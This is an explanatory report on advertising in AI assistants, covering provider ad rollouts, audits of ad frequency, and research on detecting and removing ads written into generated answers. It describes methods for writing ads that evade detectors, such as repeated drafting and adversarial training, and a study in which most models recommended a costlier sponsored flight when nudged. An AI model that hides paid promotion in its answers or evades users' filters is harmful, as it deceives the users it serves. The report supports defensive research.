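Google sells ads in AI search but has held back from putting them in its Gemini app. In January it insisted that it had no current plans for ads in the app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By the spring, Google's parent company was telling investors that AI Mode's ad formats would transfer successfully to Gemini, according to Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026).

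Copilot's ads include a generated sentence, which Microsoft calls an "ad voice", that links the ad to the conversation. When Adblock Plus tried Copilot and ChatGPT in August, Copilot wrote such a sentence and ChatGPT showed a plain box. EconoTimes reported that by October OpenAI was also using a separate model to write a neutral introduction for each ad. Both companies therefore have a model write part of the ad to fit the conversation, as in a generated native ad, but they keep that text with the labelled ad.

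Meta announced that it would use people's text and voice conversations with its AI tools to target ads on its social media platforms, except in the UK, the EU and South Korea. It said it would not use conversations about sensitive topics such as health, according to *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). A filter that checks the assistant's answers would not detect this targeting, because the ads appear on the social media platforms.

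Perplexity, an AI search company, launched ads in November 2024 and dropped them because it feared users would begin to doubt its answers, according to a Financial Times interview relayed by the marketing agency Deep Marketing (2026). Anthropic goes further than the others and promises that Claude's users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and no product placements they didn't ask for. Forrester expects that to be temporary too, since a company can attract users with an ad-free product and add advertising later.

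### What an ordinary ad blocker can hide

Software can easily find a labelled ad in a web page. The *ChatGPT Ads Penetration Study* by cloro, a company that collects data on AI answers, counted a ChatGPT response as containing an ad only if its data included a list named "ads", content from a particular OpenAI server and a tracking tag. Ordinary product recommendations had none of these.

A browser blocker can use such differences to hide the card, just as it hides boxes on other web pages. Adblock Plus and its sister product AdBlock used public filter rules to hide about 25 million ChatGPT ads between April 30 and August 17, 2026. They hid nearly 2.8 million in the final week, compared with a weekly average of about 1.6 million. The company counts only ads that its own rules recognise, so the figures exclude any that the rules missed.

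This method doesn't work in an assistant's phone app. A browser extension can change only the pages that its browser displays, and phone operating systems keep apps from altering one another's screens. Some blockers filter a phone's internet traffic and can block known advertising servers. But if the app fetches the ad from the same server as the answer, over an encrypted connection, the blocker can't remove the ad without also blocking the answer. People can still block ads on a phone by opening the assistant's website in a browser that supports ad blocking.

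Neither method helps with an ad in the prose, because the ad arrives in the same stream of text as the rest of the answer, with no separate box to hide or request to block.

### How often people see ads, and who they are

In the Brookings Institution article *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. They and Ro Encarnación had studied this with a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers run simulated accounts and record what each one receives.

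Researchers created 91 ChatGPT accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighborhood characteristics. Using 335 prompts, they generated more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. That is roughly 28 ads per 1,000 conversations. Retailers and companies in the information sector accounted for about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a single product, and all were clearly separate from the answer.

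Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 in median household income, which compounds to about 18% over $10,000 and nearly two thirds over $50,000. The researchers couldn't say why. Advertisers might have targeted those accounts, or the simulated conversations might have differed in ways that attracted ads. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

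Deda's study for SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking brands in search engines and AI answers, covered only questions with a commercial purpose. On July 23, 2026, SE Ranking put 50,006 such prompts to ChatGPT in the United States and found ads below 12,974 of the answers (26%). Google's AI Mode had shown ads for 29% of the same prompts.

The two studies found very different rates mainly because they used different questions, and the rate affects what share of a filter's alarms are correct. The hypothetical detector from the first section finds 90% of ads and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers. If ads inside answers became as common as the cards in the sock puppet audit, about 56% of its alarms would be correct. At the rate SE Ranking found with its commercial questions, 94% would be correct.

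SE Ranking also found that about one ad in seven was no closer in meaning to the user's question than an ad picked at random. Such ads are irritating but easy to ignore. For example, someone who asked about a subscription to the Star-Ledger, a New Jersey newspaper, saw an ad for a Texas electricity company.

Ads also appeared for 29% of the healthcare prompts, compared with under 3% in AI Mode. OpenAI's launch post said ads would not be eligible to appear near sensitive or regulated topics like health. The current help page uses the narrower term "personal health". SE Ranking's prompts were commercial queries, and many may fall outside that term, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI broke its own rule.

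### Do ads change the answers?

No published audit has found that ads or commercial deals change a major assistant's answers, and none appears to have tested the question directly.

SE Ranking checked whether the company in each ad also appeared in the ChatGPT answer above it. ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.6% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.4%. It cited the ad's exact landing page in only 12 cases. In a few test sessions by Adblock Plus, the assistants sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertiser.

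This fits OpenAI's promise and rules out a simple arrangement in which buying an ad guarantees a mention. But it can't rule out a small effect, because nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have mentioned those brands if they hadn't advertised. Well-known companies are also more likely both to buy ads and to earn honest mentions, so even a high overlap wouldn't prove influence.

Qiu and Mei express the missing comparison as a formula:

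P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the conversation. The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user selects it, when a commercial intervention π, such as a payment to the provider, is in place. The second is the probability for the same user and conversation without the intervention. Commercial influence is the difference between them. An outsider who collects answers from a live assistant sees only one of these situations.

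An auditor could compare a brand's mentions before and after it starts to advertise, but assistants' answers vary a great deal anyway. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 real questions about physical products from public collections of chatbot conversations and put each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, and the developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

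When the researchers asked the public version of ChatGPT the same question twice, only 18% of all the different products named in the two answers appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because their method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as an answer from ChatGPT and one from AI Overviews.

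Suppose a phone brand appears in 30% of an assistant's answers and a payment would raise that to 35%. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 1,400 answers from before the payment and 1,400 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the change. The auditor would also have to track brands that didn't advertise, in case a new phone or a change to the model caused the increase.

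Using the developer versions would make it easier to collect so many answers, but they aren't a reliable substitute for the public ones. For the same question at almost the same moment, the public and developer versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their cited websites on average.

The study also suggests that honest answers will be hard to tell from ads. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers where it recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. It called some product the best in 73% of them. The researchers did not test whether anyone had paid for these recommendations. But if ChatGPT often praises products without being paid to, a filter that treats enthusiasm as a sign of advertising will wrongly flag many honest answers.

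Other commercial deals could affect answers even without an ad. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements that give them real-time access to Reddit's discussions, and that a partnership with the publisher Axel Springer lets ChatGPT use articles from Politico and Business Insider. AI Overviews cited Reddit in 35% of the answers that listed sources. ChatGPT most often cited the technology site TechRadar, in 14% of such answers, even though OpenAI also has an agreement with Reddit. It isn't clear from these figures whether either Reddit agreement affected which products the assistants recommended.

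Better evidence may come from Europe. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits and data access for researchers.

Models favor sponsored products when told to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, after the operator gently encouraged them to. So promotion can also come from a company that builds its own chatbot on a provider's model, or from text that a website plants for assistants to read.

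### Designs that sell space inside the answer

Qiu and Mei found no provider that had disclosed running auctions for sponsored content in its generated text, but researchers have designed such auctions. Some bias word choice throughout the answer, while others insert the ad as a separate unit.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2024) divide an answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and retrieve an ad for each one according to the advertiser's bid and the ad's relevance. Suppose the chance of winning is proportional to the bid times the relevance. For a paragraph about running shoes, a car maker bids $3 with a relevance of 0.2, and a shoe maker bids $1 with a relevance of 0.9. Their scores are 0.6 and 0.9, so the shoe maker wins 60% of the time despite its lower bid.

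In the design by Dubey and colleagues (2024), advertisers bid for placement in a summary that a language model writes, such as a single paragraph covering several of their products. A filter could cut the whole paragraph.

Qiu and Mei also describe a benchmark by Hu and colleagues (2025) that compares two ways to write such ads. The model can include the ad as it writes, or write an ad-free answer and then add the promotion. With the second method, the provider briefly has the ad-free answer that a filter would later try to recover.

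### Do people notice?

People often miss ads inside answers, according to Qiu and Mei, who cite several experiments, including *Ads that Talk Back* by Tang and colleagues (2025) and work by Salvi and colleagues (2026). They add that people can find answers with ads as helpful as answers without them, or more helpful. A user who sees nothing wrong with an answer has no reason to check it, which strengthens the case for a filter that checks automatically.

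Ines Zelch, who helped build some of the first detectors for these ads, told Adblock Plus that many participants in an early user study didn't expect advertising in generated text and often failed to notice it. She thought this would leave them open to influence.

Qiu and Mei call the effects of hidden ads behaviorally consequential. They cite work by Tohidi and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's framing shifted people's attitudes while the facts stayed the same. But a shift in attitude doesn't show that hidden ads change what people buy, and people who find an answer helpful may not follow its advice.

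Labelled ads are only a rough comparison. When SE Ranking advertised its own products in ChatGPT for about two weeks, people saw the ads more than 97,000 times and clicked 1,263 times, but very few signed up. The company suspected that its most likely customers were on paid plans without ads.

Labels also create a conflict between honesty and a smooth answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asks people to compare ad positions, with and without disclosure, while keeping the question, answer and ad the same. It notes that an ad inside an answer may read smoothly without a label but feel intrusive with one, while an ad at the end disrupts less and may attract less attention. A provider that wants both attention and a pleasant answer therefore has a reason to put the ad inside the answer without a label, though consumer law and its own promises weigh against doing so.

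## Can a small model spot an ad written into an answer, and can advertisers avoid it?

In published tests, small models have found most of the ads that other language models wrote into answers. The best one missed about one ad in a hundred, even when the ads were written in a style missing from its training data. Most did far worse on unfamiliar styles. An advertiser with a copy of the detector can also test an ad on it before anyone reads the answer.

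### The first detectors

Most of this research builds on Webis Generated Native Ads 2024, a dataset by Schmidt and colleagues. They imagined a provider that lets advertisers choose a product, the qualities to praise and the questions whose answers should mention it, and leaves the writing to a language model.

To imitate this, the researchers picked ten commercial topics, such as banking, cars and vacations, and collected 4,868 search phrases that many advertisers compete for. They sent each phrase twice to YouChat and twice to Microsoft Copilot, two assistants that search the web, and kept 11,303 answers. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, then added ads for products from a prepared list to copies of these answers. The researchers kept a copy only if GPT-4 had changed a single sentence, which left 6,041 answers with ads. They didn't have to label the ads by hand because they knew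 which sentence had changed.

Their detectors were sentence classifiers that processed two neighbouring sentences at a time. Suppose an answer about savings contains the sentences "Online banks often pay higher rates. Check the fees before you open an account." In the version with an ad, the second sentence becomes "Check the fees before you open an account, or enjoy effortless saving with BrightBank" (an invented brand). The training data includes both versions of the second sentence, each paired with the sentence before it and labelled as an ad or not. From thousands of such pairs, the model learns to predict whether the second sentence would plausibly follow the first in an answer without ads.

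Schmidt and colleagues trained two small models, MiniLM and MPNet, in this way. They also gave three larger language models a description of the task without training them for it. The table shows the results on test ads from all ten topics.

| Detector | Trained for the task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Yes | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| MPNet | Yes | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 | No | 0.48 | 0.77 |
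| Mistral 7B | No | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Alpaca 7B | No | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The small models had an advantage because GPT-4 wrote both their training ads and the test ads from the same instructions. The larger models relied only on a general idea of advertising, which also fits many honest answers to commercial questions. For example, GPT-4 flagged a list of T-shirts as an ad in an answer to someone who had searched for T-shirts.

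Three people then labelled 50 of GPT-4's false positives and 50 of the ads it had missed, without knowing which were which. At least two of the three saw advertising in 26 of the false positives, so part of GPT-4's low precision comes from disagreement about what counts as an ad. That disagreement explains few of the misses, since the people spotted 47 of those 50 ads. Today's large models are several generations newer and may do much better without being trained for this task.

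The small models had also learned GPT-4's writing habits. When GPT-4 couldn't link the ad to the answer naturally, it often used a stock phrase such as "for those who", which appeared in 399 cases. A detector that relies on such a phrase will miss ads written without it.

The researchers also trained versions on nine topics and tested them on the tenth. When the tenth topic was vacations, MiniLM still found practically every ad, but its precision fell to 0.73 because it mistook much more of the ad-free travel writing for advertising. Nearly all the ads that the small models missed were closely related to the question, such as one for PNC Virtual Wallet in an answer about PNC's online banking.

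### A competition between ad writers and detectors

Touché is a yearly series of research competitions. In 2025, one of its tasks asked teams to write ads into answers and to detect them (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). Teams could develop their detectors on the 2024 dataset, but the organisers tested the detectors on new ads. The organisers used 9,062 new questions, four search assistants, real products from search advertising and several language models as ad writers. The detection test had 6,748 answers, 2,055 of them with an ad.

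Detectors that had looked almost perfect did much worse on the new ads. *Git Gud at Touché* (Kamani, Taqi and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.995 on the 2024 data for the largest detector from Git Gud, a team from Habib University in Pakistan. In the competition, the better of two versions scored 0.639. It raised few false alarms, with a precision of 0.983, but missed more than half of the ads. *JU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the F1 score of a detector from JU-NLP, a team from Jadavpur University in India, fell from 0.990 to 0.511. The organisers' MiniLM detector, which they had trained on the 2024 data, found only 48% of the new ads.

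The winner was a JU-NLP detector with an F1 score of 0.773. It found 76% of the ads, and 79% of the answers it flagged contained one. Another JU-NLP detector flagged practically every answer, so it found all the ads, and its precision of 0.305 was the share of answers that contained one. Its F1 score of 0.467 was higher than those of six of the sixteen detectors in the test.

To score the ads each team wrote, the organisers used a detector that the teams couldn't see. The organisers had trained it on the new data, and it found 98% of the ads in the detection test.

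| Ad writer | How it tried to hide the ads | Share of ads found |
|---|---|---|
| JU-NLP (better version) | Trained to prefer less obvious ads | 72% |
| TeamCMU | Kept the least detectable of ten drafts | 86% |
| Git Gud (two versions) | Rewrote drafts that its own detector caught | 91% and 92% |
| Organisers' baseline | Added the product and its qualities at the end | Over 99% |

JU-NLP had the language model Mistral 7B write several versions of each answer with the ad in it. A second copy of Mistral scored how obvious the promotion was, and the team trained the writer to prefer the less obvious versions. It isn't clear how much the training helped. In the team's own comparison, 28% of the trained model's ads escaped the organisers' detector, compared with 27% for a Mistral model without this training. Dutta and colleagues warn that models without the training may have scored well partly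 because they sometimes left the promotion out.

The organisers also read up to 100 answers from each entry to see why their detector failed. It tended to miss ads for products nearly identical to the subject of the question, such as an ad for a PlayStation 4 console in an answer about whether someone could play online games on a PS4. It also missed ads whose selling points were scattered through the answer, and ads that opened with a connecting phrase such as "in addition". Its false alarms often involved bold text, headings or the verb "consider".

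In a second edition in 2026, teams have to detect the ad, mark it, and rewrite the answer without it, according to Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026*.

### Training the writer and the detector against each other

TeamCMU, from Carnegie Mellon University, used each side of the task to improve the other. *TeamCMU at Touché* (Kim, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) calls this method adversarial co-evolution. The team's first detector, trained only on the 2024 dataset, was about 98% accurate on held-out answers from that dataset. But when the team had a language model write ads with techniques from marketing research, such as storytelling, the detector found only 35% of them.

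The team then made harder training examples. They had five language models write ads from twelve prompts, which ranged from a hard sell to an indirect mention. They also had GPT-4o write indirect promotions and neutral descriptions of real products from Wikipedia. The neutral descriptions were meant to keep the detector from treating every product name as an ad. Trained on examples arranged by difficulty, the new detector found 92% of the ads that the first one had mostly missed.

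The team next had the ad writer produce ten drafts of each answer and kept the one that this improved detector rated least likely to contain an ad. The detector's recall fell from 92% to 50%.

In a second method, the team generated five drafts for each training example and trained the writer on the least detectable one. The trained writer needed only one draft per answer. The detector found 62% of its ads, or 46% when the team made the writer's wording less random.

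### Seven detectors and four styles of ad

The competition changed the questions, products and ad writers at once, so its results can't isolate the effect of an ad's style. Heineking and colleagues separated these effects. They used Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, a version of the competition's data with 44,727 answers, 13,996 of which contain an ad. The prompts used to generate these ads specified each ad's position and form, such as a follow-up question, but not its style.

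The researchers trained seven detectors on this dataset. They then had language models write the 1,904 test ads again in the four styles described earlier, which combine an overt or covert approach with an emotional or rational appeal. The models that had written the training ads and a newer group, including GPT-5 mini and two versions of Llama 4, each produced a test set in every style, for a total of eight. The newer models also produced a ninth set using the original prompts. The questions, original answers and products stayed the same, so any change in recall had to come from how the models wrote the ads.

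Under the covert-rational prompt, the model had to mention the product smoothly, give rational reasons and hide that it was promoting anything. It also had to avoid openings such as "consider" and "for those", which had made earlier ads recognizable.

Three of the detectors were sentence classifiers of the kind Schmidt and colleagues had introduced, built on MiniLM, MPNet and the newer ModernBERT. Two were token classifiers, built on BERT and ModernBERT. A token classifier reads the whole answer and labels each token as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, the rest of the ad or ordinary text.

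The other two detectors were much simpler and worked on one sentence at a time. The random forest used many decision trees, which voted on whether a sentence was an ad based on the words it contained. The support vector machine (SVM) classified each sentence using the average of its words' numerical representations. The researchers included these two because phones and older computers may not be able to run the larger detectors.

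The table compares the recall of all seven on familiar ads and on covert-rational ads from the newer models.

| Detector | Type | Familiar ads | Covert-rational ads, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Token classifier | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| BERT | Token classifier | 0.983 | 0.905 |
| ModernBERT | Sentence classifier | 0.977 | 0.808 |
| MiniLM | Sentence classifier | 0.938 | 0.627 |
| MPNet | Sentence classifier | 0.926 | 0.592 |
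| Random forest | Word-based | 0.914 | 0.430 |
| SVM | Word-based | 0.812 | 0.508 |

On familiar ads, the random forest performs nearly as well as MPNet. When the style and the writer change, the random forest misses more than half of the ads, which suggests that it mostly learned particular words. The ModernBERT token classifier's performance barely changes. It misses 3 of the 1,904 familiar ads and 22 in its worst test set, the covert-emotional ads from the newer models.

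Heineking and colleagues think the token classifiers did better because they have the whole answer as context and can connect, say, a flattering adjective with a product name elsewhere in the text. But even the best one was less reliable at marking where an ad begins and ends, and a filter needs those boundaries to cut the ad out.

Covert ads were harder to detect than overt ones in all 28 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 26. Rational appeals were significantly harder to detect than emotional ones in 20 of the 28, perhaps because emotional appeals need extra words that give them away. Overt, emotional ads were the easiest to catch, and most of the detectors built on language models found more of them than of the familiar ads. A filter is therefore best at catching gushing promotions, which a reader is also likely to notice, and worst at catching short factual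 mentions.

Ads from the newer models were significantly harder to detect in 17 of 28 comparisons. Those models date from 2025, and providers now have much stronger ones, so detectors trained on older ads may miss more new ads than these results suggest.

To decide whether a drop in recall was more than chance, the researchers used odds ratios. One example compares how MiniLM did on familiar ads and on covert-emotional ads from the newer models. It found 1,785 familiar ads and missed 119, so it caught 15 for every one it missed. Of the covert-emotional ads, it found 1,355 and missed 549, or about 2.5 for every miss. The odds ratio is the second number divided by the first:

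(1,355 / 549) ÷ (1,785 / 119) = 0.165

Recall, the share of ads caught, fell from 0.938 to 0.712. The odds of catching an ad fell to about a sixth of what they were, which looks like a more dramatic drop. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.13 to 0.20, and a ratio of 1 would mean no change, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

### What happens when ads are rare

If ads were rarer in an assistant's answers than in these test sets, a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false, as the invented example in the first section showed. The published figures are enough to calculate that share for real detectors.

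On the familiar test set, MiniLM found 1,785 ads with a precision of 0.976, so about 44 of its alarms (2.4%) were false. It wrongly flagged about 1% of the 4,316 answers without ads. The ModernBERT token classifier found 1,901 ads with a precision of 0.995, so it raised about 10 false alarms, or 0.2% of the answers without ads.

Now suppose that only 1% of answers contain an ad. Among 10,000 answers, 100 have an ad and 9,900 don't.

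| Detector | Ads found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (token) | 100 | 22 | 18% |
| MPNet (sentence) | 93 | 33 | 26% |
| MiniLM (sentence) | 94 | 101 | 52% |
| Random forest | 91 | 529 | 85% |

If the ads are familiar, about half of MiniLM's alarms would be wrong, and about a fifth of ModernBERT's. With covert-rational ads from the newer models, MiniLM would find only 63 of the 100 ads but raise as many false alarms as before, so 62% of its alarms would be wrong.

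Someone who reads 20 ad-free answers a day would get a false alarm about once a day from the random forest, every five days from MiniLM, and every three weeks from ModernBERT. The MiniLM and ModernBERT rates are tolerable if the filter only highlights text. But no large provider has said it sells ads inside answers, so the share of answers that contain them may be close to zero today. In that case, nearly every alarm would be false, even with the best detector.

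False alarms might be more or less common in everyday use than in these tests. Most of the test questions were commercial, and answers to such questions often sound promotional, so a filter might raise fewer false alarms on answers about history or grammar. But the test answers came from Brave, Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat, and ChatGPT's enthusiastic shopping advice might set off more.

### An advertiser who can test drafts

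An advertiser can install a copy of a local filter, as it can with a web ad blocker, and so can a provider that writes ads for its customers. Either could run the filter on a draft ad and, if the filter catches it, write another.

If the detector catches a share *r* of drafts and every draft is an independent attempt, the average number of drafts needed to get one past it is:

1 / (1 − *r*)

MPNet's recall on covert-rational ads from the newer models is 0.592, so an advertiser would need an average of 1 / 0.408, or about 2.5, drafts to get one past it. Against the ModernBERT token classifier, which has a recall of 0.989, the average is 1 / 0.011, or about 91. The detectors differ much more by this measure than by recall because the number of drafts needed depends on the share that get through, and MPNet lets through 37 times as many.

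Evasion would still be possible if it took 91 drafts, since an ad may be only a sentence or two long. But a provider that writes each ad to fit the conversation would have to produce and check all the drafts while the user waited.

The formula assumes that the drafts don't resemble one another, and TeamCMU's results roughly test this assumption. Its detector caught 92% of single drafts, so if the drafts were independent, it would catch all ten in about 43% of cases (0.92 to the tenth power). When the team chose the least detectable of ten drafts, the detector still caught 50%. With less random wording, the prediction was 31% and the result 48%. In both cases, extra drafts helped ads evade detection less than the formula predicts, and the gap was larger when the drafts were more alike.

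Some ads are also harder to hide than others. A detector may catch every draft of a grammar answer that has to mention a car, but miss the first draft of an answer about consoles that advertises one. A few hard-to-hide ads can push the average far above 91, but an advertiser can drop those and run the rest.

Git Gud's entry shows how a good detector can still catch many ads when the number of drafts is limited. The team's program rewrote an ad whenever the team's own detector caught it, up to ten times. In a later test by the organisers, the same detector still found 74% of the ads from one of the team's writers and 51% from the other. The formula makes this plausible, because a detector with a 95% chance of catching each independent draft has a 60% chance of catching all ten.

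Repeated drafting is also the crudest method. An advertiser who trains a writing model against the detector, as TeamCMU did, does most of the work during training and then needs only one draft per answer.

### How a filter's makers could respond

Defenders can respond by retraining the detector on the ads it misses. A MiniLM detector trained on the 2024 dataset found 48% of the competition's ads. In Heineking and colleagues' work, one trained on the newer data found 94% of similar ads. The two test sets differed but came from the same collection of questions and products, so most of the gain probably came from better training examples.

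Those examples have to resemble the ads that users will actually get. Training on examples that TeamCMU invented raised its detector's recall on the team's own ads from 35% to 92%. In the competition, the detector raised far fewer false alarms than the MiniLM detector, which had never trained on such examples (precision was 0.945 against 0.728), but it found only 48% of the organisers' ads, no more than MiniLM did. A filter's makers would therefore need a steady supply of real ads, perhaps reported by users, much as volunteers supply filter lists. Advertisers could also get each new version and start testing drafts against it the same day.

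A detector that advertisers can't copy would be much harder to beat. The organisers tested every team's detector on every team's ads. TeamCMU had used its own detector to choose drafts that would escape it, and that detector caught only 23% of the team's ads but 66% of the ads from other teams. The organisers' hidden detector caught 86% of TeamCMU's ads, so much of the evasion worked only against the team's own detector.

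This is awkward for a local filter, because everyone who runs the detector on their own device has a copy of it. A detector on a private server would be harder to study, but users would have to send their conversations there. One compromise would be to give users different detectors, so that a draft that gets past one might not get past the others.

For that to work, the detectors would have to differ in more than their version number. TeamCMU chose its drafts to evade one detector, but the drafts also got past others it had trained on similar data more often. Recall for one of these detectors fell from 85% to 52%.

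Several detectors could also check the same answer, which would help if they miss different ads. Heineking and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much two detectors' misses overlap. The index is the number of ads both miss divided by the number at least one misses, so it is 1 when they miss exactly the same ads. The highest average for any pair was 0.452, for MiniLM and MPNet, so even the two most similar detectors often missed different ads.

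If that average also holds for covert-rational ads from the newer models, about 463 of the 1,904 ads would get past both detectors. MiniLM alone missed about 710 and MPNet about 777. A filter that flags an answer when either detector does would have a recall of about 0.76, compared with 0.63 for MiniLM alone. An advertiser who could run both detectors would need about four drafts on average to get an ad past them, instead of two or three for one detector. The user would also get the false alarms of both detectors, and the combination would still be far weaker than the ModernBERT token classifier on its own.

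### Ads that the tests did not include

Heineking and colleagues know of no public dataset of real ads that a language model has written into its answers, so researchers had to create their own. In both Webis datasets, an assistant wrote a complete answer, and then a different language model added an ad to it. That may have made detection easier, because a sentence classifier flags sentences that don't fit their neighbours, and a sentence that another model has altered may stand out for reasons unrelated to advertising.

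A provider could have the same model write the answer and the ad together. JU-NLP's writer worked roughly like this, and its ads were the hardest in the competition to detect, though its training may also have contributed. In the auction designs where advertisers bid to influence each token, there might be no separate ad. Heineking and colleagues expect token classifiers to detect promotion spread through an answer better than sentence classifiers do, but they have not yet tested this.

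They also wrote their prompts to avoid the style of the training ads, but they did not select drafts that escaped the detectors or train a model to write such drafts. The best detector's recall of 0.989 therefore applies to an advertiser who changes style without checking whether the new ads escape detection. Nobody has published a test of that detector against TeamCMU's methods.

Covert ads people wrote for real customers give some idea of how much harder the task can be. For *CHASM*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform where people often share their experiences with products. They removed posts with an advertising label and had five students look for covert ads among the rest, using signs such as purchase links in the comments or praise for a single brand. The students identified 612 covert ads. Another 1,127 posts discussed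 products but did not appear to be ads.

The researchers tested 15 AI models without training them for the task. GPT-4o had the best F1 score, 0.597. It found 84% of the covert ads, but more than half of its detections were wrong. After training on part of the dataset, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.421 to 0.756. As in the work of Schmidt and colleagues, a small trained model beat larger untrained ones, but its score was still far below the 0.99 or higher that the best detectors reach on synthetic ads.

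The comparison is loose because the posts included pictures and comments as well as text. The labels are also less certain, since the researchers couldn't check who had been paid. On 50 test questions whose answers the researchers had agreed on, a single student was right 78% of the time, and using majority votes for the difficult posts raised this to 94%. With synthetic ads, researchers know the correct answer because they ordered the ads themselves. Anyone who trains a filter on suspected ads from a real assistant would face the same uncertainty as the students.

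## Can the promotional part be removed without damaging the answer?

A filter can detect that an answer contains an ad without locating the ad exactly. To remove the ad, the filter has to find where it starts and ends, and the remaining text has to read properly and still answer the question.

The 2026 edition of the Touché competition treats locating ads and removing them as separate tasks. In the removal task, teams are told where each ad is, so a mistake in locating it can't affect the result. People score the cleaned answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the question and correctness, and a language model scores it from 0 to 1. Teams presented their systems in September, and the workshop programme lists one talk on removing ads, by the Code-Doctors team. Most of the evidence on how well models rewrite text still comes from other tasks, such as summarising.

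In the organisers' own example, a user asks for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker, and the assistant recommends three, from OXO, County Line Kitchen and Braun. The last three sentences are an ad for a cold brew tea bottle from Bird & Blend Tea Co., though the first of them only asks whether the user would also like cold brew on the go. Cutting those three sentences removes the whole ad and nothing else. A rule against brand names would delete all four products and leave almost nothing. A cut that started one sentence too early would also remove the assistant's closing remark that the three options should suit the user. That loss would be harmless, but in another answer an equally small error could remove a warning about a medicine's side effects.

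How much of the original answer a filter can recover depends on how the ad was inserted. In *LLMAdBench*, a model rewrites only the ad so that it flows with the text around it. The rest of the answer stays the same, so deleting the ad restores the original.

*PILA* (2026) also starts from a finished, ad-free answer, but a second model rewrites that answer to include the ad. If the model changes a neighbouring sentence to prepare for the ad, deleting the ad leaves that change behind. PILA puts tags around the ad so the provider can track it. A filter could easily find the ad from those tags, so a provider that wants people to read the ad has good reason to remove them before sending the answer.

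Other methods never produce an ad-free answer that a filter could recover. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts next-token probabilities while the model is writing, so the ad is worked into the answer from the start. A filter can only approximate what the assistant would have written without the ad.

### Marking the ad word by word

Suppose a user asks which nasal spray reverses an opioid overdose. The correct answer is Narcan, the best-known brand of the drug naloxone. The assistant's provider has sold a mention to Larkfield Pharmacy, an invented company, so the answer begins, "The spray is Narcan, which contains naloxone and which Larkfield Pharmacy delivers the same day." The assistant then tells the user to call emergency services, spray one dose into one nostril, and give another after two to three minutes if the person doesn't respond.

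The token classifiers that Heineking and colleagues trained would label every token in this answer. Each advertising label has one form for the first token of a passage and another for the tokens that continue it. "Narcan" would be labeled as the item (the product), "Larkfield" as the start of the advertiser's name, "Pharmacy" as its continuation, and "delivers the same day" as the rest of the ad. Everything else would get the label for ordinary text.

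The table gives the F1 scores of two token classifiers at marking these passages in the familiar test ads and in ads that newer models wrote in new styles.

| Ads | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.726 | 0.798 |
| Overt-emotional | 0.745 | 0.787 |
| Overt-rational | 0.698 | 0.766 |
| Covert-emotional | 0.649 | 0.707 |
| Covert-rational | 0.595 | 0.691 |

ModernBERT detected advertising in about 99% of the answers with covert-rational ads, but it correctly marked only 69% of the passages in them. The short factual mentions that readers are least likely to notice are also the hardest to cut out cleanly.

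Under the researchers' strict measure, a passage counts as found only if the detector labels every token in it correctly and doesn't extend the label beyond it. If the detector marks one word too many, the passage counts as missed, and the detector's version of it also counts as a false positive.

Suppose an advertising passage is 20 words long, and the detector marks 19 of them plus 3 words of non-advertising text. Scoring by word overlap would give a precision of 19/22 and a recall of 19/20, for an F1 score of 0.90. With exact matching, the F1 score for this passage is zero. Confusing the advertiser's name with the product's also counts as an error, even though a filter would probably cut both. The 2026 competition scores overlap instead, which is closer to what a filter needs.

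Exact matching therefore makes the detectors look worse at cutting than they would be in practice. But a small error can still reverse a sentence's meaning if the extra word cut is "not", and removing the whole ad requires the detector to find every part of it. Heineking and colleagues also counted the answers in which a detector had marked all the passages correctly. Both detectors did this significantly less often for covert-rational ads than for familiar ones, whether older or newer models had written them.

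### Cutting, rewriting and flagging

In the Narcan example, the detector is correct if it marks "Narcan" as the advertised item, but the filter can still damage the answer when it acts on that label. The table gives an invented but plausible failure for each method.

| Method | What the user reads | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the marked words | "The spray is, which contains naloxone and which." | The name is missing and the sentence is broken |
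| Cut the whole sentence | Only the instructions for giving the dose | The user doesn't know what to spray |
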